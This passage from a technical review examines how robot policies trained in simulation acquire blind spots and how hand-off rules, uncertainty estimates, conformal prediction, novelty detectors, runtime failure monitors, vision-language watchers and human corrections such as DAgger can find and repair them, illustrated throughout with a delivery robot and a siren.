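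Ramakrishnan and colleagues correct for this by estimating the shares in the real world. Let a be the share of states that are agent blind spots, h the share that are human blind spots, and n the share where either can act safely. They assume that the simulator contains only human blind spots and safe states, and the demo world only agent blind spots and safe states, both in realistic proportions:

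h / (h + n) = 0.2

a / (a + n) = 0.1

a + h + n = 1.

The first equation gives h = n/4 and the second gives a = n/9. Substituting both into the third gives

n (1 + 1/4 + 1/9) = 1, so n = 36/49 ≈ 0.73, h = 9/49 ≈ 0.18 and a = 4/49 ≈ 0.08.

Human blind spots are therefore 2.25 times as common as agent blind spots, not 200 times. The group resamples the labelled data to match these shares and trains two random forests, one for human blind spots and one for agent blind spots.

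The estimate depends on situations appearing in the data in realistic proportions. If engineers staged sirens until half of the demonstrated states were agent blind spots, the same equations would put the agent's share at 0.44 instead of 0.08, and the robot would hand over control far too readily. Filling a simulator with difficult night scenes would similarly inflate the human's share.

The equations also have no term for a state that is a blind spot for both the agent and the human, and Ramakrishnan and colleagues say they do not handle this case.

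### Choosing between agent and human

In operation, the two forests give each state a probability pₐ that it is a blind spot for the agent and a probability pₕ that it is one for the human. Under the hand-off rule, the agent acts if pₐ ≤ pₕ, and otherwise the human acts. The probabilities in this table are made up to illustrate the rule.

| Situation | pₐ | pₕ | Who acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear crossing by day | 0.02 | 0.05 | Robot |
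| Siren by day | 0.90 | 0.05 | Human |
| Unlit cyclist at night | 0.03 | 0.70 | Robot |
| Siren and unlit cyclist at night | 0.90 | 0.70 | Human |

In the last row, the human gets control despite having a 70% chance of being in a blind spot. The rule has no third option, such as keeping the robot at the kerb until one of the two dangers has passed.

It also ignores the size of the difference. With pₐ = 0.02 and pₕ = 0.01, the human has to take over, although both are almost certainly safe. If an error costs C and a hand-off costs k, it would make more sense to involve the human only when

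(pₐ − pₕ) C > k.

With C = 100 and k = 5, the difference would have to exceed 0.05. Ramakrishnan and colleagues mention alternatives, such as preferring the agent whenever it can act or minimising the number of hand-offs. They chose the simple rule to show how well the two forests locate the dangers. The rule assumes that the human can step in at once, fully aware of what is happening.

### Colored fruit and hidden ambulances

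The 2019 version of Catcher has fruits that differ in color and size. The simulator contains red and blue fruits of a single size, so the agent learns to ignore size. The human sees only blue fruits, which may be small or large. In the "real" game, small red fruits are the human's blind spots and large blue fruits are the agent's. A large red fruit would be new to both, but neither list of blind spots includes it. The agent senses 76 features for the color, size and position of a fruit, plus 20 texture features as distractors.

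The other test is a simulated three-lane highway, where the agent can move left, move right or stay in its lane. Five features describe the agent's own lane, 27 each describe the nearest cars, trucks and ambulances, and another 20 describe trees as distractors. The agent trained without ambulances and the human without trucks. In both tests, the "human" was a program trained by reinforcement learning in the demo world.

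Ramakrishnan and colleagues compared four ways of acting in the "real" versions: the agent acted alone, the human acted alone, the learned forests decided which of them acted, or an "optimal" hand-off policy decided. They obtained the optimal policy by training another program in the real version, with its rewards, to choose between the agent's action and the human's. Nobody could do that training safely on a street, but it shows what good choices can achieve.

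In Catcher, the learned hand-off did almost as well as the optimal one, and much better than the agent or the human alone, across different mixes of agent and human blind spots. The results on the highway were similar, though even the optimal hand-off received less reward there as the share of agent blind spots rose, because a car surrounded by ambulances may have no safe move, whether the agent or the human is driving.

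Feature selection was essential. When all features were used, the human always had control, so the team did only as well as the human alone. On the highway, trees were green in simulation but red in the demonstrations and the real version. If any feature can count as missing, red trees are present at every mismatch, so every mismatch is attributed to the agent rather than the human. The forests then learn that the agent is in danger wherever trees are red, which is everywhere it will work. A detector of unusual inputs would make the same mistake, because the trees really are unusual.

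The group also had the simulated human make random errors on the highway. Performance fell, but the learned hand-off held up better than the alternatives because it gave the agent more control where both could act. It even beat the "optimal" policy, which relied on the human too much because it had trained with one who made no random errors.

These results show that the steps work together when their assumptions hold, but they give little evidence of how often that would happen elsewhere, because the experiments were built around those assumptions. The simulated human knew nothing about trucks, and the designers gave the agent a ready-made set of ambulance features. Ramakrishnan and colleagues expect performance to depend on how closely the features track the dangers. With a noisy feature that detects 30% of ambulances, the agent could hand over control for those but would still drive past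 the others. Many modern policies also learn directly from camera images and have no list of named features. The group suggests building a library of features taken from deep neural networks, such as a car detector, but leaves this to future work.

Temming reported in 2019 that the researchers still needed to test the system in the real world. Nobody appears to have published a test of the hand-off method with people or physical robots since then. Related work has also mostly stayed in simulation. *Compensating for Sensing Failures via Delegation in Human-AI Hybrid Systems* (2023) describes a manager program that chooses between a human driver and an automated one when the current driver is likely to miss something on the road. The manager learns from penalties for collisions. *Optimizing Delegation in Collaborative Human-AI Hybrid Teams* (2024) adds the aim of intervening as seldom as possible,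 which the 2019 rule lacks, and tests its manager in simulated driving. A manager that learns from simulated collisions can learn only about dangers that the simulator contains.

### Missing knowledge or careless execution

The 2019 method gives the same label to a human's slips and a human's ignorance. That may be good enough for deciding who should act right now, but the two need different remedies. A courier who can't hear sirens needs a warning light, while one who hears them and crosses anyway needs training or a reminder.

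*A Bayesian Approach to Identifying Representational Errors* (Ramakrishnan, Unhelkar and colleagues, 2021) presents a way to tell the two apart, called the Generative Error Model (GEM). In this model, an observer watches an actor, either a person or a machine, and tries to explain the actor's mistakes. The observer knows all the relevant features, the best action in every state, and when an error occurred.

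GEM describes the actor with two unknowns. The first is a list b with one entry for each feature, equal to 1 if the actor can't perceive that feature. The actor fills the gap with an assumption, for example that there is no siren, and so has an imagined state s′ in place of the real state s. The second unknown is the noise level η. With probability 1 − η the actor takes the best action for the imagined state, and with probability η a random one. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each combination after the observer has seen the actions a₁, a₂ and so on:

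P(b, η | data) ∝ P(b) P(η) × Πᵢ Σₛ′ P(s′ | sᵢ, b) P(aᵢ | s′, η).

Suppose two couriers each visit a crossing 20 times, with a siren on four of the visits, and each makes four mistakes. Courier A crosses during all four sirens. Courier B crosses during one siren and waits needlessly on three quiet visits. If η = 0.4, the highest noise level allowed in the GEM experiments, the actor takes the wrong action for the imagined state with probability 0.2, because a random choice between two actions is wrong half the time.

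Each crossing during a siren has probability 0.8 if the courier can't hear the siren and 0.2 otherwise, so Courier A's four crossings multiply the odds of deafness by 4⁴ = 256. Courier B's one crossing multiplies the odds by 4, but three correct waits divide them by 4³ = 64, so the evidence favours normal hearing by 16 to 1. Both couriers made the same number of mistakes, but only A's mistakes all involve the same feature. The quiet visits affect the inference about hearing only by helping to estimate η. Because A made no mistakes on those visits, a lower η fits better, which strengthens the evidence for deafness.

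The first experiment used a simulated agent that had to collect green objects and avoid red ones on a grid of 100 squares. The agent couldn't see color, assumed everything was green, and took a random action 10% of the time. After 100 observations, GEM gave the correct list of blind spots a probability of 70%, compared with 12.5% for a guess among the eight possible lists. Its estimate of the noise was poor, with 40% as the most likely rate of random actions instead of 10%. Estimating the noise still helped, because when the agent acted at random 30% of the time, a version of GEM that fixed the noise at 1% mistook random actions for additional blind spots.

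In the other experiment, human participants studied a menu of three dishes for two minutes, then prepared 25 dishes from memory in a mock kitchen, with a short look at the menu after every five. The recipes called for salt and sugar, but the experimenters had made the two impossible to tell apart. About 24% of the 2,420 recorded actions were errors. Confusing salt and sugar accounted for 7.23% of actions, and forgetfulness and other slips for 16.78%.

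GEM had to work out which of 14 kitchen locations, three at most, held something the participant couldn't identify. It found the exact set about 30% of the time, compared with 0.2% for guessing, and was about as accurate as a version given a rough estimate of how noisy people's behavior was. GEM also inferred that participants most likely mistook the salt for sugar. But its most likely answer for a single cook was usually wrong, if a partly correct set counts as wrong. The experimenters also knew where the blind spot was, because they had planted it.

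GEM needs an observer who knows every feature, which limits its use for a robot on a new street, where nobody has the complete list. It fits better where one party sees everything, as in the paper's example of an AI pilot that trains with a restricted view of a simulator while a human watches the whole simulation. The evidence can also be ambiguous, because the same mistakes may come from either an actor with a consistent blind spot and little noise or a very careless actor with no blind spot. The answer then depends heavily on prior assumptions.

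### Training a machine for what people find hard

The hand-off method leaves the agent's policy unchanged after simulation and changes only the division of work. A machine can also learn to account for its human partner's weaknesses. Wilder, Horvitz and Kamar (2020) tried this in *Learning to Complement Humans* on classification tasks, where the machine either answers itself or incurs a penalty for consulting a person.

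Engineers usually train a machine to be as accurate as possible alone, then work out when it should ask a person. Wilder and colleagues trained the machine and the rule for when to ask together, so that the machine's accuracy counts for less on cases it will pass to a person. They used recorded answers from volunteers who had sorted images of galaxies into five classes, and from pathologists who had looked for the spread of breast cancer in 127 images of lymph nodes under time pressure.

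On the galaxies, joint training reduced the combined penalty for errors and questions by 39% on average for the simplest model in one family, and by about 9% for larger ones. The gains on the cancer images were smaller. When all errors counted equally, they averaged 4.5% for the simplest model and under 2% for larger ones, and some of the differences were statistically uncertain because there were few images. Joint training helped most when the model was too simple to learn everything, and when one kind of error, such as a missed cancer, was worse than another.

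The cancer task also gives some support to the idea that human blind spots are regions a program can find. Two features were enough to pick out 10% of the images, which contained over 68% of the pathologists' errors. The jointly trained model made no errors on these images, compared with 29% for the model trained alone. In exchange, it made more errors on a group of images where the pathologists were almost perfect.

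Wilder and colleagues had the correct answer for every training image, whereas the 2019 method has only mismatches to learn from. Labeling a galaxy also doesn't change it, but a robot's action changes what it meets next. *Learning Complementary Policies for Human-AI Teams* (2023) deals with choices of action instead of labels. Its method learns a policy that complements the human's and a router that sends each decision to one or the other. It also covers teams of several people with different strengths. For the delivery robot, this would mean training it most on unlit cyclists and other situations that its human partner handles badly, and accepting more mistakes at crossings where the human will take over anyway.

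## Finding gaps without a demonstrator

Demonstrations and corrections take people's time, so it would help if the robot could find its own gaps. Researchers have tried to make this possible by measuring how uncertain the policy is or how unfamiliar the observation is, and by running a second program that monitors the robot and raises an alarm.

### When several copies of a policy agree

A common way to measure uncertainty is to train several copies of a policy from different random starting points and compare their choices. The copies tend to agree where the training data determined which choice to make and to differ elsewhere.

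Suppose the delivery robot has five copies of its crossing policy and no microphone. After enough practice in the virtual town, all five assign going a value of almost exactly 1. A siren around the corner doesn't change their input, so they still agree on that value even though it is now wrong.

A cleverer calculation would not help. Let s₁ be the crossing without a siren and s₂ the crossing with one. If O(s₁) = O(s₂), then for every function u,

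u(O(s₁)) = u(O(s₂)).

Here u could be the disagreement among any number of copies or the output of a neural network of any size. If u involves chance, the probability of an alarm is still the same in both states, so an alarm that goes off during 30% of sirens also goes off on 30% of quiet visits. That is no better than flagging visits at random. The same is true of a robot with a memory, as long as everything it has recorded so far is identical in the two cases.

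The blind-spot map can't distinguish the two visits either, but it can flag "clear crossing" as a whole because, unlike the robot's own uncertainty, it uses labels from someone who hears the siren.

If the robot has a microphone, disagreement among the copies may expose the gap. The virtual town has no sirens, so each copy keeps the siren weight it started with. If those weights were set at random to, say, 0.8, −0.5, 0.3, −1.4 and 0.1, the copies would value going at 1.8, 0.5, 1.3, −0.4 and 1.1 when the siren sounds. Waiting is worth 0, so four copies would go and one would wait. This disagreement is a useful warning, but it depends on how widely the starting weights vary. If they were all between −0.1 and 0.1, all five copies would value going at 0.9 or more, and none would wait.

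### What conformal prediction guarantees

Conformal prediction turns a model's scores into a set of options that contains the right one with a stated probability. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) uses it to decide when a robot should ask a person. In the paper's system, KnowNo, a language model receives a written description of the scene and an instruction, such as "place the bowl in the microwave" when there are two bowls on the counter. The model proposes four next steps, the program adds "an option not listed here", and the model gives each of the five a probability.

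To calibrate the system, engineers collect N example situations and mark the right option in each. The score of an example is 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the right option, so a high score means a bad miss. With ε as the error rate they are willing to accept, they sort the scores from low to high and take the one at rank

k = ⌈(N + 1)(1 − ε)⌉,

where the brackets mean rounding up. Call this score q̂. In a new situation, the robot keeps every option with a probability of at least 1 − q̂. If one option remains, the robot carries it out, and otherwise it asks a person to choose.

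This works because the score of a new situation from the same source as the examples is equally likely to take any rank among the N + 1 scores. So with probability at least 1 − ε, its score is at most q̂, which means the right option is in the set. The error rate stays within the limit even if the model's probabilities are inaccurate, but a poor model leads to larger sets and more questions.

Ren and colleagues tested KnowNo on a real robot arm that sorted toy food according to a simulated person's preferences, only some of which the model had been told. With a target success rate of 75%, the arm completed 74% of the tasks, compared with 38% when it never asked for help. It needed help at least once in 92% of the trials. They also tried an ensemble that ran the model on each question with 20 different sets of examples. In some scenarios none of the 20 runs chose the right option, so the ensemble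 gave that option a probability of zero.

The crossing example shows what the guarantee does not cover. Suppose a robot has no microphone, and engineers calibrate it on 400 real visits, four of them with a siren. At every visit, the robot gives "go" a probability of 0.999 and "wait" a probability of 0.001. Each of the 396 quiet visits gets a score of 0.001, and each of the four siren visits gets a score of 0.999.

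| Accepted error rate ε | Rank k | q̂ | Options kept | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 341 | 0.001 | Go | Never asks |
| 2% | 393 | 0.001 | Go | Never asks |
| 0.5% | 399 | 0.999 | Go, wait | Asks on every visit |

In the first row, the robot goes every time a siren is sounding, yet the guarantee still holds because going is right on 99% of visits and the engineers required only 85%. The guarantee covers the average over all situations, so the robot can fail every time in a rare kind of situation without violating it. The robot's behavior switches at an ε of about 1.2%, but no setting makes it ask only when a siren is sounding.

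It also assumes that the robot meets the same kinds of situations in service as in calibration. If engineers calibrate in the virtual town, the stated error rate applies only there. Ren and colleagues add that the text must describe the relevant objects, the robot must be able to carry out the chosen step, and the person must answer faithfully. In their kitchen test, KnowNo planned correctly in 87% of trials, just above the target of 85%, but the robot completed only 76% of the tasks.

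### Novelty detection

A novelty detector measures how far an observation is from the training data. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) uses a version called random network distillation. One neural network with fixed random weights turns each observation into a list of numbers. Engineers train a second network to reproduce those numbers for observations in the training data. The second network's error is usually larger on unfamiliar observations because it wasn't trained on them, so the error can be used to measure novelty.

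If the delivery robot's microphone is connected to such a detector, a siren should cause a large error even if the crossing policy doesn't use sound. Because nobody has to think of sirens in advance, novelty detection is the most promising of the three approaches for a danger that the robot can sense but its makers forgot.

But a jackhammer, a street musician and the first snow of the year also cause large errors. Suppose a siren sounds on 1% of visits, something new but harmless occurs on 20%, and the two are independent. A detector that flags everything new raises about 20 false alarms for each siren, so its precision is 4.8%. That may be tolerable, because at the earlier penalty of 0.05 per question, the robot loses only about 0.01 per visit by asking at each alarm. But if every real street has something new, like the red trees in the driving game, the robot asks on every visit.

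In their 2019 paper, Ramakrishnan and colleagues expected novelty detection to have low precision because distance from the training data becomes uninformative when an agent has many redundant and distractor features. For example, if a real street differs from the virtual town by 1 in each of 20 harmless features, its distance from the town is √20 ≈ 4.47. A siren that adds a difference of 1 in another feature raises the distance by about 2.5%, to √21 ≈ 4.58. Ordinary variation between streets could easily hide that increase.

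In their 2020 article, Ramakrishnan and colleagues object that outlier detection wouldn't help the robot without a microphone, because it receives no unusual input to detect. They add that outliers are rare, isolated cases, whereas a blind spot is a whole region where the simulator and the world don't match.

Engineers can reduce the false alarms by training the detector on recordings from real streets, so that it stops flagging red trees and snow. But if the recordings include sirens, it will stop flagging those too, even though the policy still drives on. A novelty score depends on the detector's training data and does not directly measure whether the robot's action is right.

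### Alarms while the robot works

Many recent monitors for learned robot policies are designed to detect coming failure rather than novelty. Römer and colleagues' system, FIPER, combines random network distillation with a measure of uncertainty in the policy's actions. The policies it monitors produce actions partly at random, so FIPER samples a batch of possible next movements and measures their entropy, which is low when the movements fall into a few tight groups and high when they are scattered. Variance would be misleading because it can also be high when a robot has two very different good plans, such as passing an obstacle on the left or the right.

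The tests of FIPER covered five tasks. Simulated robots sorted blocks, stacked blocks and pushed a T-shaped object into position, while real robots folded a rope into a pretzel and pushed a chair. To cause failures, the test data included changes to conditions such as block size, rope position and chair position. The monitor learned only from successful runs, 50 for each simulated task and 10 for each real one. The table gives averages over the five tasks, with alarm time as a share of the longest run allowed.

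| When the alarm goes off | Failures caught | Successful runs with a false alarm | Time of alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty and entropy both high | 91% | 35% | 30% |
| Both high, stricter thresholds | 72% | 16% | 47% |
| Either one high | 100% | 95% | 2% |

Requiring both signs removes most of the false alarms that novelty alone causes. One rival method, which measured only the distance from familiar observations, raised a false alarm in 76% of successful runs. The figures in the first row somewhat overstate performance, because Römer and colleagues chose the threshold type and time-window length that did best on these same tasks.

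FIPER also uses conformal prediction, but its guarantee differs from KnowNo's. Because it is calibrated only on successful runs, the method can limit how often a normal, successful run triggers an alarm, but it does not limit how often a failure is missed. The thresholds behind the 91% figure lack even the false-alarm guarantee. *FailureSpot* (2026) likewise sets its thresholds from successful runs of tasks the robot has already seen.

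Requiring both signs would probably backfire at the delivery robot's crossing. A siren might raise the novelty score, but the policy learned to go when the crossing is clear and ignores the sound, so its possible movements stay tightly grouped, the entropy remains low, and the monitor raises no alarm. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) presents Sentinel, a monitor that treats erratic behaviour, such as plans that conflict from one moment to the next, as one of its warning signs. This check would also miss the problem, because the robot ignores the siren and crosses smoothly. Monitors of this type are better at catching a robot that fumbles than a blind spot, which typically produces a confident mistake.

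A monitor can also learn from recorded failures. *ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) trains a detector on images from successful and failed runs, then predicts how the scene will look to that detector after the robot's next planned movements. It raises an alarm if either the present or the predicted scene looks like a failure. In a simulated test with the general-purpose robot policy OpenVLA, ReAP's balanced accuracy (the average of the share of failures it caught and the share of successful runs in which it raised no alarm) was 0.77, compared with 0.81 for FIPER. But ReAP raised its first alarm earlier, on average 33% of the way through a failed run, compared with 81% for FIPER, with missed failures counted as 100%.

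Predicting an action's consequences is closer to what the crossing requires, since going is dangerous only because of what happens next. But a detector trained on failed runs from the virtual town would have learned nothing about ambulances.

### Vision-language models as watchers

Vision-language models take in images and text and answer in words. Their vast training data covers fire engines, police tape and traffic law, so they may recognise dangers that the robot's simulator lacked. In *A Semantic Observer Layer for Autonomous Vehicles*, Runwal, Gajare and colleagues (2026) propose running such a model alongside a car's driving software. The model would judge the scene once or twice a second and start a fail-safe manoeuvre if it found something wrong.

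One study gave a 7-billion-parameter NVIDIA model five frames from each five-second stretch of video and asked for a one-word answer, such as "Anomaly" or "Normal". The clips came from practice material for the British hazard perception test, which learner drivers have to pass. The best version of the model took about half a second per answer and caught 51 of 66 hazards (77%), but it also flagged 84 of 180 normal cases, so only 38% of its alarms were right. A more heavily compressed version was slightly faster but caught just 11% of the hazards, even though it had matched a less compressed version on still images.

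Runwal and colleagues set targets of catching at least 90% of hazards and having at least 80% of alarms be correct. They write that the system meets the second target, but that result comes from still images of road damage, not from the video test. They also say the system must not be the only layer of safety. The video test checked only whether a scene was unusual, not whether the car was doing the wrong thing.

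*Action-Conditioned VLM Monitoring for Autonomous Vehicle Semantic Anomalies* (Adejumo, Ankalkope and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that checks whether a car responds correctly to what is around it. A picture of a stop sign on a billboard is unusual, for example, but the car is only wrong if it brakes for it. The model processes a short segment of video that ends 2.5 seconds before the full clip does, and predicts whether a good driver would continue, slow down, stop or wait. It then compares this prediction with how the car moved. This is similar to looking for action mismatches in a demonstration, except that the model takes the demonstrator's place.

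On 235 computer-generated clips, the monitor caught 77% of the wrong actions and raised a false alarm on 12% of the correct ones. A simpler version that judged the whole video in one step caught 54%, with 7% false alarms. Adejumo and colleagues also report results for a closely related variant that used a decision time marked by hand for each clip. It caught 65 of 70 cases in which the car reacted to something harmless, but only 19 of 40 in which the car failed to react to a real hazard, which is the kind of error a robot makes when it ignores a siren.

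That variant took a median of 46.9 seconds per clip on a powerful graphics processor, so in this form it could not stop a car in time. The researchers also chose the wording of one instruction after trying more than 30 versions on the same clips, so the results may be worse on new scenes. Nobody has yet tested the monitor on real footage. *Can VLMs Unlock Semantic Anomaly Detection?* (2025) also warns that prompting such models alone is unreliable for this work, and proposes a more structured analysis of the scene.

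Avride, which operates sidewalk delivery robots, says it already uses a watcher of this type. *Context is king* (Nefedov, 2026), an article by the company's head of autonomous delivery, describes how each robot sends a camera snapshot to the cloud every few seconds. A vision-language model checks the picture against a detailed list of situations, such as an active crime scene, and alerts a remote assistant if it finds one. Avride does not let the model steer, because the delay and the dependence on a connection would make that unsafe. Nefedov calls the pipeline "exceptionally accurate" but gives no detection or false alarm rates, so the article is evidence that the company finds the idea useful, but not that it works well.

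### Does a model that knows about sirens need a demonstrator?

An existing large language model can explain that traffic should give way to an ambulance with its siren on. Engineers could also ask it what their simulator lacks, and get a list that includes emergency vehicles, before any robot goes near a street. Walking a robot past a crossing hundreds of times in the hope of meeting one siren might therefore seem wasteful. This is a serious objection to collecting demonstrations, and for many dangers it is probably right.

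But a watcher can't use its knowledge of sirens if it receives no evidence of one. The identity u(O(s₁)) = u(O(s₂)) holds for models of any size. A watcher that gets only camera images can react to flashing lights or to cars pulling over, but not to a siren around the corner when the street looks normal. Avride's account mentions snapshots but not sound. To use this knowledge, engineers would first have to realise that sound matters, then give the model audio as well.

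The answer also has to come in time. Suppose a watcher receives a picture every 5 seconds and takes half a second to judge it, and a remote assistant takes another 3 seconds to look and press stop. In the worst case, the whole process takes 8.5 seconds. In that time a robot moving at 1.5 metres per second rolls almost 13 metres, enough to cross most two-lane roads, and an ambulance moving at 15 metres per second covers about 128 metres. The robot could instead wait at the kerb for a verdict before each crossing, which is practical if the verdict takes half a second but not if it takes 47 seconds.

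Local rules are harder to supply. Pulling over makes sense for a car, but a robot halfway across the road might do better to finish crossing than to stop, and a city may have its own rule for sidewalk robots. Adejumo and colleagues state that their monitor does not test compliance with local traffic law. Engineers can write the local rules they know into the model's instructions, but some important customs are unwritten, such as which side street the fire brigade uses to turn round.

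A model's general knowledge also doesn't include the weaknesses of one particular robot. *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Anomaly Detection in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) argues that a language model monitoring a vehicle needs a description of that vehicle's abilities and limits, because a car tuned for crowded streets fails in different ways from one tuned for country roads. Comparing the robot with a human demonstration doesn't require this description, because the comparison uses the action the robot actually planned.

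The measured detection rates should not count too heavily against the objection, because the models in the two driving studies were small by current standards (7 billion and 27 billion parameters) and larger ones may well do better. Delay also doesn't matter if the model works on recordings. Engineers could run it overnight on demonstration logs to mark the moments where the robot's plan looks wrong, even if it took 47 seconds or more per clip. People would still have to check a sample of those marks, as with any noisy labels.

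### Which gaps still need a person

The dangers each method can catch depend mainly on whether any sensor registers them and whether they look unusual. The entries for the delivery robot are inferred from how the methods work, not from a test.

| Gap | Policy's own uncertainty | Novelty detector | Vision-language watcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Siren out of sight, no microphone | No | No | Only through visible clues, such as cars pulling over |
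| Siren, with a microphone that the policy ignores | Only if the copies happen to disagree | Yes, among many false alarms | Only if the model receives sound |
| Police officer waving the robot back | Unlikely | Unreliable, since people at crossings are familiar | Possibly, if the answer comes in time |
| Unwritten local custom | No | No | No |
| Wheel slipping on wet leaves | Often | Often | Perhaps, but late |

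A person is hardest to replace in the first and fourth rows, where the robot's data lacks the evidence or the model lacks knowledge of the right action. In the other rows, automatic methods can reduce the human work. In the novelty example, a detector connected to a microphone flags about 208 of every 1,000 visits, including all 10 with sirens. A person could review those recordings and label the robot's planned action in each, instead of attending all 1,000 visits. But the reviewer would need the sound as well as the pictures, and a detector without a microphone would have no signal for selecting the 10 siren visits. Somebody who can hear has to be at the crossing when a siren sounds to discover that the robot needs a microphone.

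## Repairing the policy or the simulator once a gap is found

A delivery robot can use a blind-spot map to decide where to ask for help, but it will keep needing help in those places until engineers fix the problem. They can retrain the policy on what people do when they take over on real streets, or add the missing content to the simulator and retrain the policy there. If the blind spot involves a siren, either repair also requires giving the robot an input that registers it.

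### Training on the states the robot reaches

The simplest way to learn from people is to imitate them with behaviour cloning, which the 2019 method used to predict human actions. Here, the model fitted to a person's recorded actions controls the robot itself. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, explain why this often goes wrong over long runs. Suppose a robot errs on 1% of steps while it is on the person's path. In the worst case, one error takes it somewhere the recordings never covered, and it errs at every step after that. The expected number of errors over T steps is then

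Σ (1 − 0.99ᵗ), for t from 1 to T.

Suppose a robot has a 1% chance of error at each step on the expert's path, and errs at every step after its first error. It would average about 0.5 errors in 10 steps and 37 in 100. A robot that returned to the path after each error would average 0.1 and 1. In general, a policy with an error rate of ε in the states the expert visits can make as many as T²ε errors over T steps when it acts alone.

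Ross and colleagues propose a loop called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation:

1. The expert does the task, and engineers train a first policy on the recordings.
2. The policy does the task itself.
3. The expert labels every state it reached with the action she would have taken there.
4. Engineers add these labels to all the earlier data and train a new policy on the whole set.
5. They repeat steps 2 to 4 and keep the policy that does best in a validation test.

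DAgger's labels cover the states on the learner's own path, including places the expert would never go. In a kart-racing game, plain imitation of a human driver did not improve with more laps, because the laps were nearly identical and none showed how to recover from a mistake. With DAgger, the kart stopped falling off the track after 15 rounds of one lap each. In Super Mario Bros., the expert always jumped well before an obstacle, so the imitator had no examples of what to do when pressed up against one and often got stuck there. DAgger's policies also got stuck, but they received labels for that position and learned to get out. The demonstrators in Catcher left the same kind of gap in the data by avoiding bad fruit.

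DAgger comes with a guarantee. If J is the total cost of a run, then after enough rounds at least one of the policies satisfies

J(policy) ≤ J(expert) + u T ε* + a constant.

Here u is the most that one wrong action can add to the cost if the expert acts from then on, and ε* is the error rate of the best policy the learner could represent, measured over the states visited in training. When the expert can quickly undo a mistake, u is small and the cost grows in proportion to T instead of T². But nobody can undo a mistake like blocking an ambulance, so the guarantee is weaker for the dangers that matter most here.

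The original form of DAgger is also unsafe on a street. The robot would roll out in front of the ambulance while the expert only recorded that it should wait. Ross and colleagues let the expert control a random share of the steps, but that share won't reliably include the moment when the ambulance approaches. In later versions, a person watches and takes over when she sees trouble, and the robot then trains on what she did.

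### Corrections on physical robots

Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *TRANSIC*, applied this idea to a robot arm that had learned four steps of assembling a small table in simulation. A person watched it work on the real parts and took over with a hand controller when it erred or got stuck. Retraining the original policy on such interventions tended to erase what it had learned in simulation, and two methods that retrained it succeeded in about 43% and 46% of trials. Jiang and colleagues instead left the original policy unchanged and trained a second, "residual" policy to predict how far the person's correction had moved the robot. A learned switch decided when to add the predicted correction to the original policy's action.

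The table shows success in 20 real trials per task. The third column gives the results for a policy trained with randomised simulation and altered images, but no corrections.

| Task | Corrections collected | Success without corrections | Success with corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push the tabletop into a corner | 62 | 35% | 100% |
| Reach and grasp a leg | 434 | 60% | 95% |
| Insert the leg | 489 | 15% | 45% |
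| Screw in the leg | 58 | 35% | 85% |

The average success rate rose from 36% to 81%. Insertion needed the most corrections and still failed more often than it succeeded, so the number of corrections is a poor predictor of how well a repair will work.

Newer systems start from general-purpose robot policies. In *PreferenceFlow*, Tang, Shi and colleagues (2026) had a robot arm insert Ethernet, USB and SATA connectors and a charger. For each task, they collected 50 runs in which a person took control for about two to five seconds, a total of roughly two to four minutes. They compared each human movement with the one the robot would have made from the same starting point, then trained a model to prefer the human movement and used it to nudge the robot's actions. Over 200 trials, success rose from 69% to 90.5%, while retraining the policy directly on the human movements gave 84.5%. The original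 policy had learned from demonstrations, not in a simulator, so the result shows how much a few minutes of correction can improve precision but doesn't measure how well corrections close a sim-to-real gap.

Other work tries to reduce the supervision. *UniIntervene* (2026) reports 8.6% higher average success and a 57% lower rate of human intervention on five real robot-arm tasks than HiL-SERL, a method that combines human corrections with reinforcement learning. In *AutoIntervene*, Tang and Zhi (2026) let the robot decide when to call an operator. Their program compares each planned movement with recorded movements from moments when the cameras saw something similar. If the planned movements repeatedly differ too much from the recorded ones, the operator takes over, and her movements become training data if the run succeeds. On real tasks with two arms, this took less operator time and led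 to higher success after retraining than letting the operator decide when to step in.

At the delivery robot's crossing, however, this program would probably never call anyone. The robot goes in nearly all the recordings of clear crossings, so they strongly support the plan to go. The blind-spot map, or a person who hears the siren, would have to start the correction.

Poor corrections do more harm when repairing a policy than when mapping its blind spots. Teegavarapu and colleagues found that the human's action was better than the robot's in only 51.8% to 69.9% of corrections, and they recommend treating corrections as soft guidance. *ROVE* (2026) raises the same concern about humanoid robots, which are hard to control remotely. A policy that treats every intervention as expert advice can learn the operator's hesitation and errors, so ROVE learns to estimate which movements were worth copying.

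### A correction needs something to attach to

If the robot without a microphone is trained with DAgger at a crossing where a siren sounds on 1% of visits, then after 1,000 visits the expert will have labelled the observation "clear crossing" with "go" 990 times and "wait" 10 times. The policy that agrees with the most labels goes every time. It would switch to waiting only if sirens sounded on more than half of the visits, because imitation gives every disagreement the same weight, regardless of how much harm it does. The robot that learned from rewards switched at one in 101. Engineers could lower the imitation threshold to one in 101 by giving each "wait" label 100 times the weight, but the robot would still do the same thing on every visit.

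In DAgger's guarantee, ε* can't fall below 1% at this crossing, because every policy without sound disagrees with the expert at least 1% of the time. More rounds of DAgger don't change this. If engineers connect a microphone, the policy can tell the 10 siren visits apart from the others and learn the expert's consistent label for them, so ε* can fall to zero.

The residual policy has the same limit. Jiang and colleagues gave it the original policy's observations and chosen action. If both are the same with and without the siren, the correction will be too. They also tested gaps that the robot's cameras did not directly show, such as high-friction tape stuck to the tabletop. The residual policy did not need to detect the tape, because it was there in every trial and the same kind of correction was right each time. The siren is present on only some visits, so no single correction suits them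 all.

Sometimes the robot's history already contains the missing distinction. Tang and Zhi point out that a scene can look much the same at two stages of a task that need different movements. Their program tells the stages apart by tracking how far the task has progressed. The robot at the kerb can't use its history this way unless something it recorded earlier depends on the siren.

### What randomisation can vary

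Changing the simulator avoids teaching the robot on a busy street. The most common method, domain randomisation, trains a policy in many versions of the simulator instead of one. Let ξ be the list of quantities that vary, such as friction and lighting, and let p be the distribution from which the program draws them. Training looks for the policy π with the highest average reward across those versions:

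maximise E[J(π, ξ)], with ξ drawn from p,

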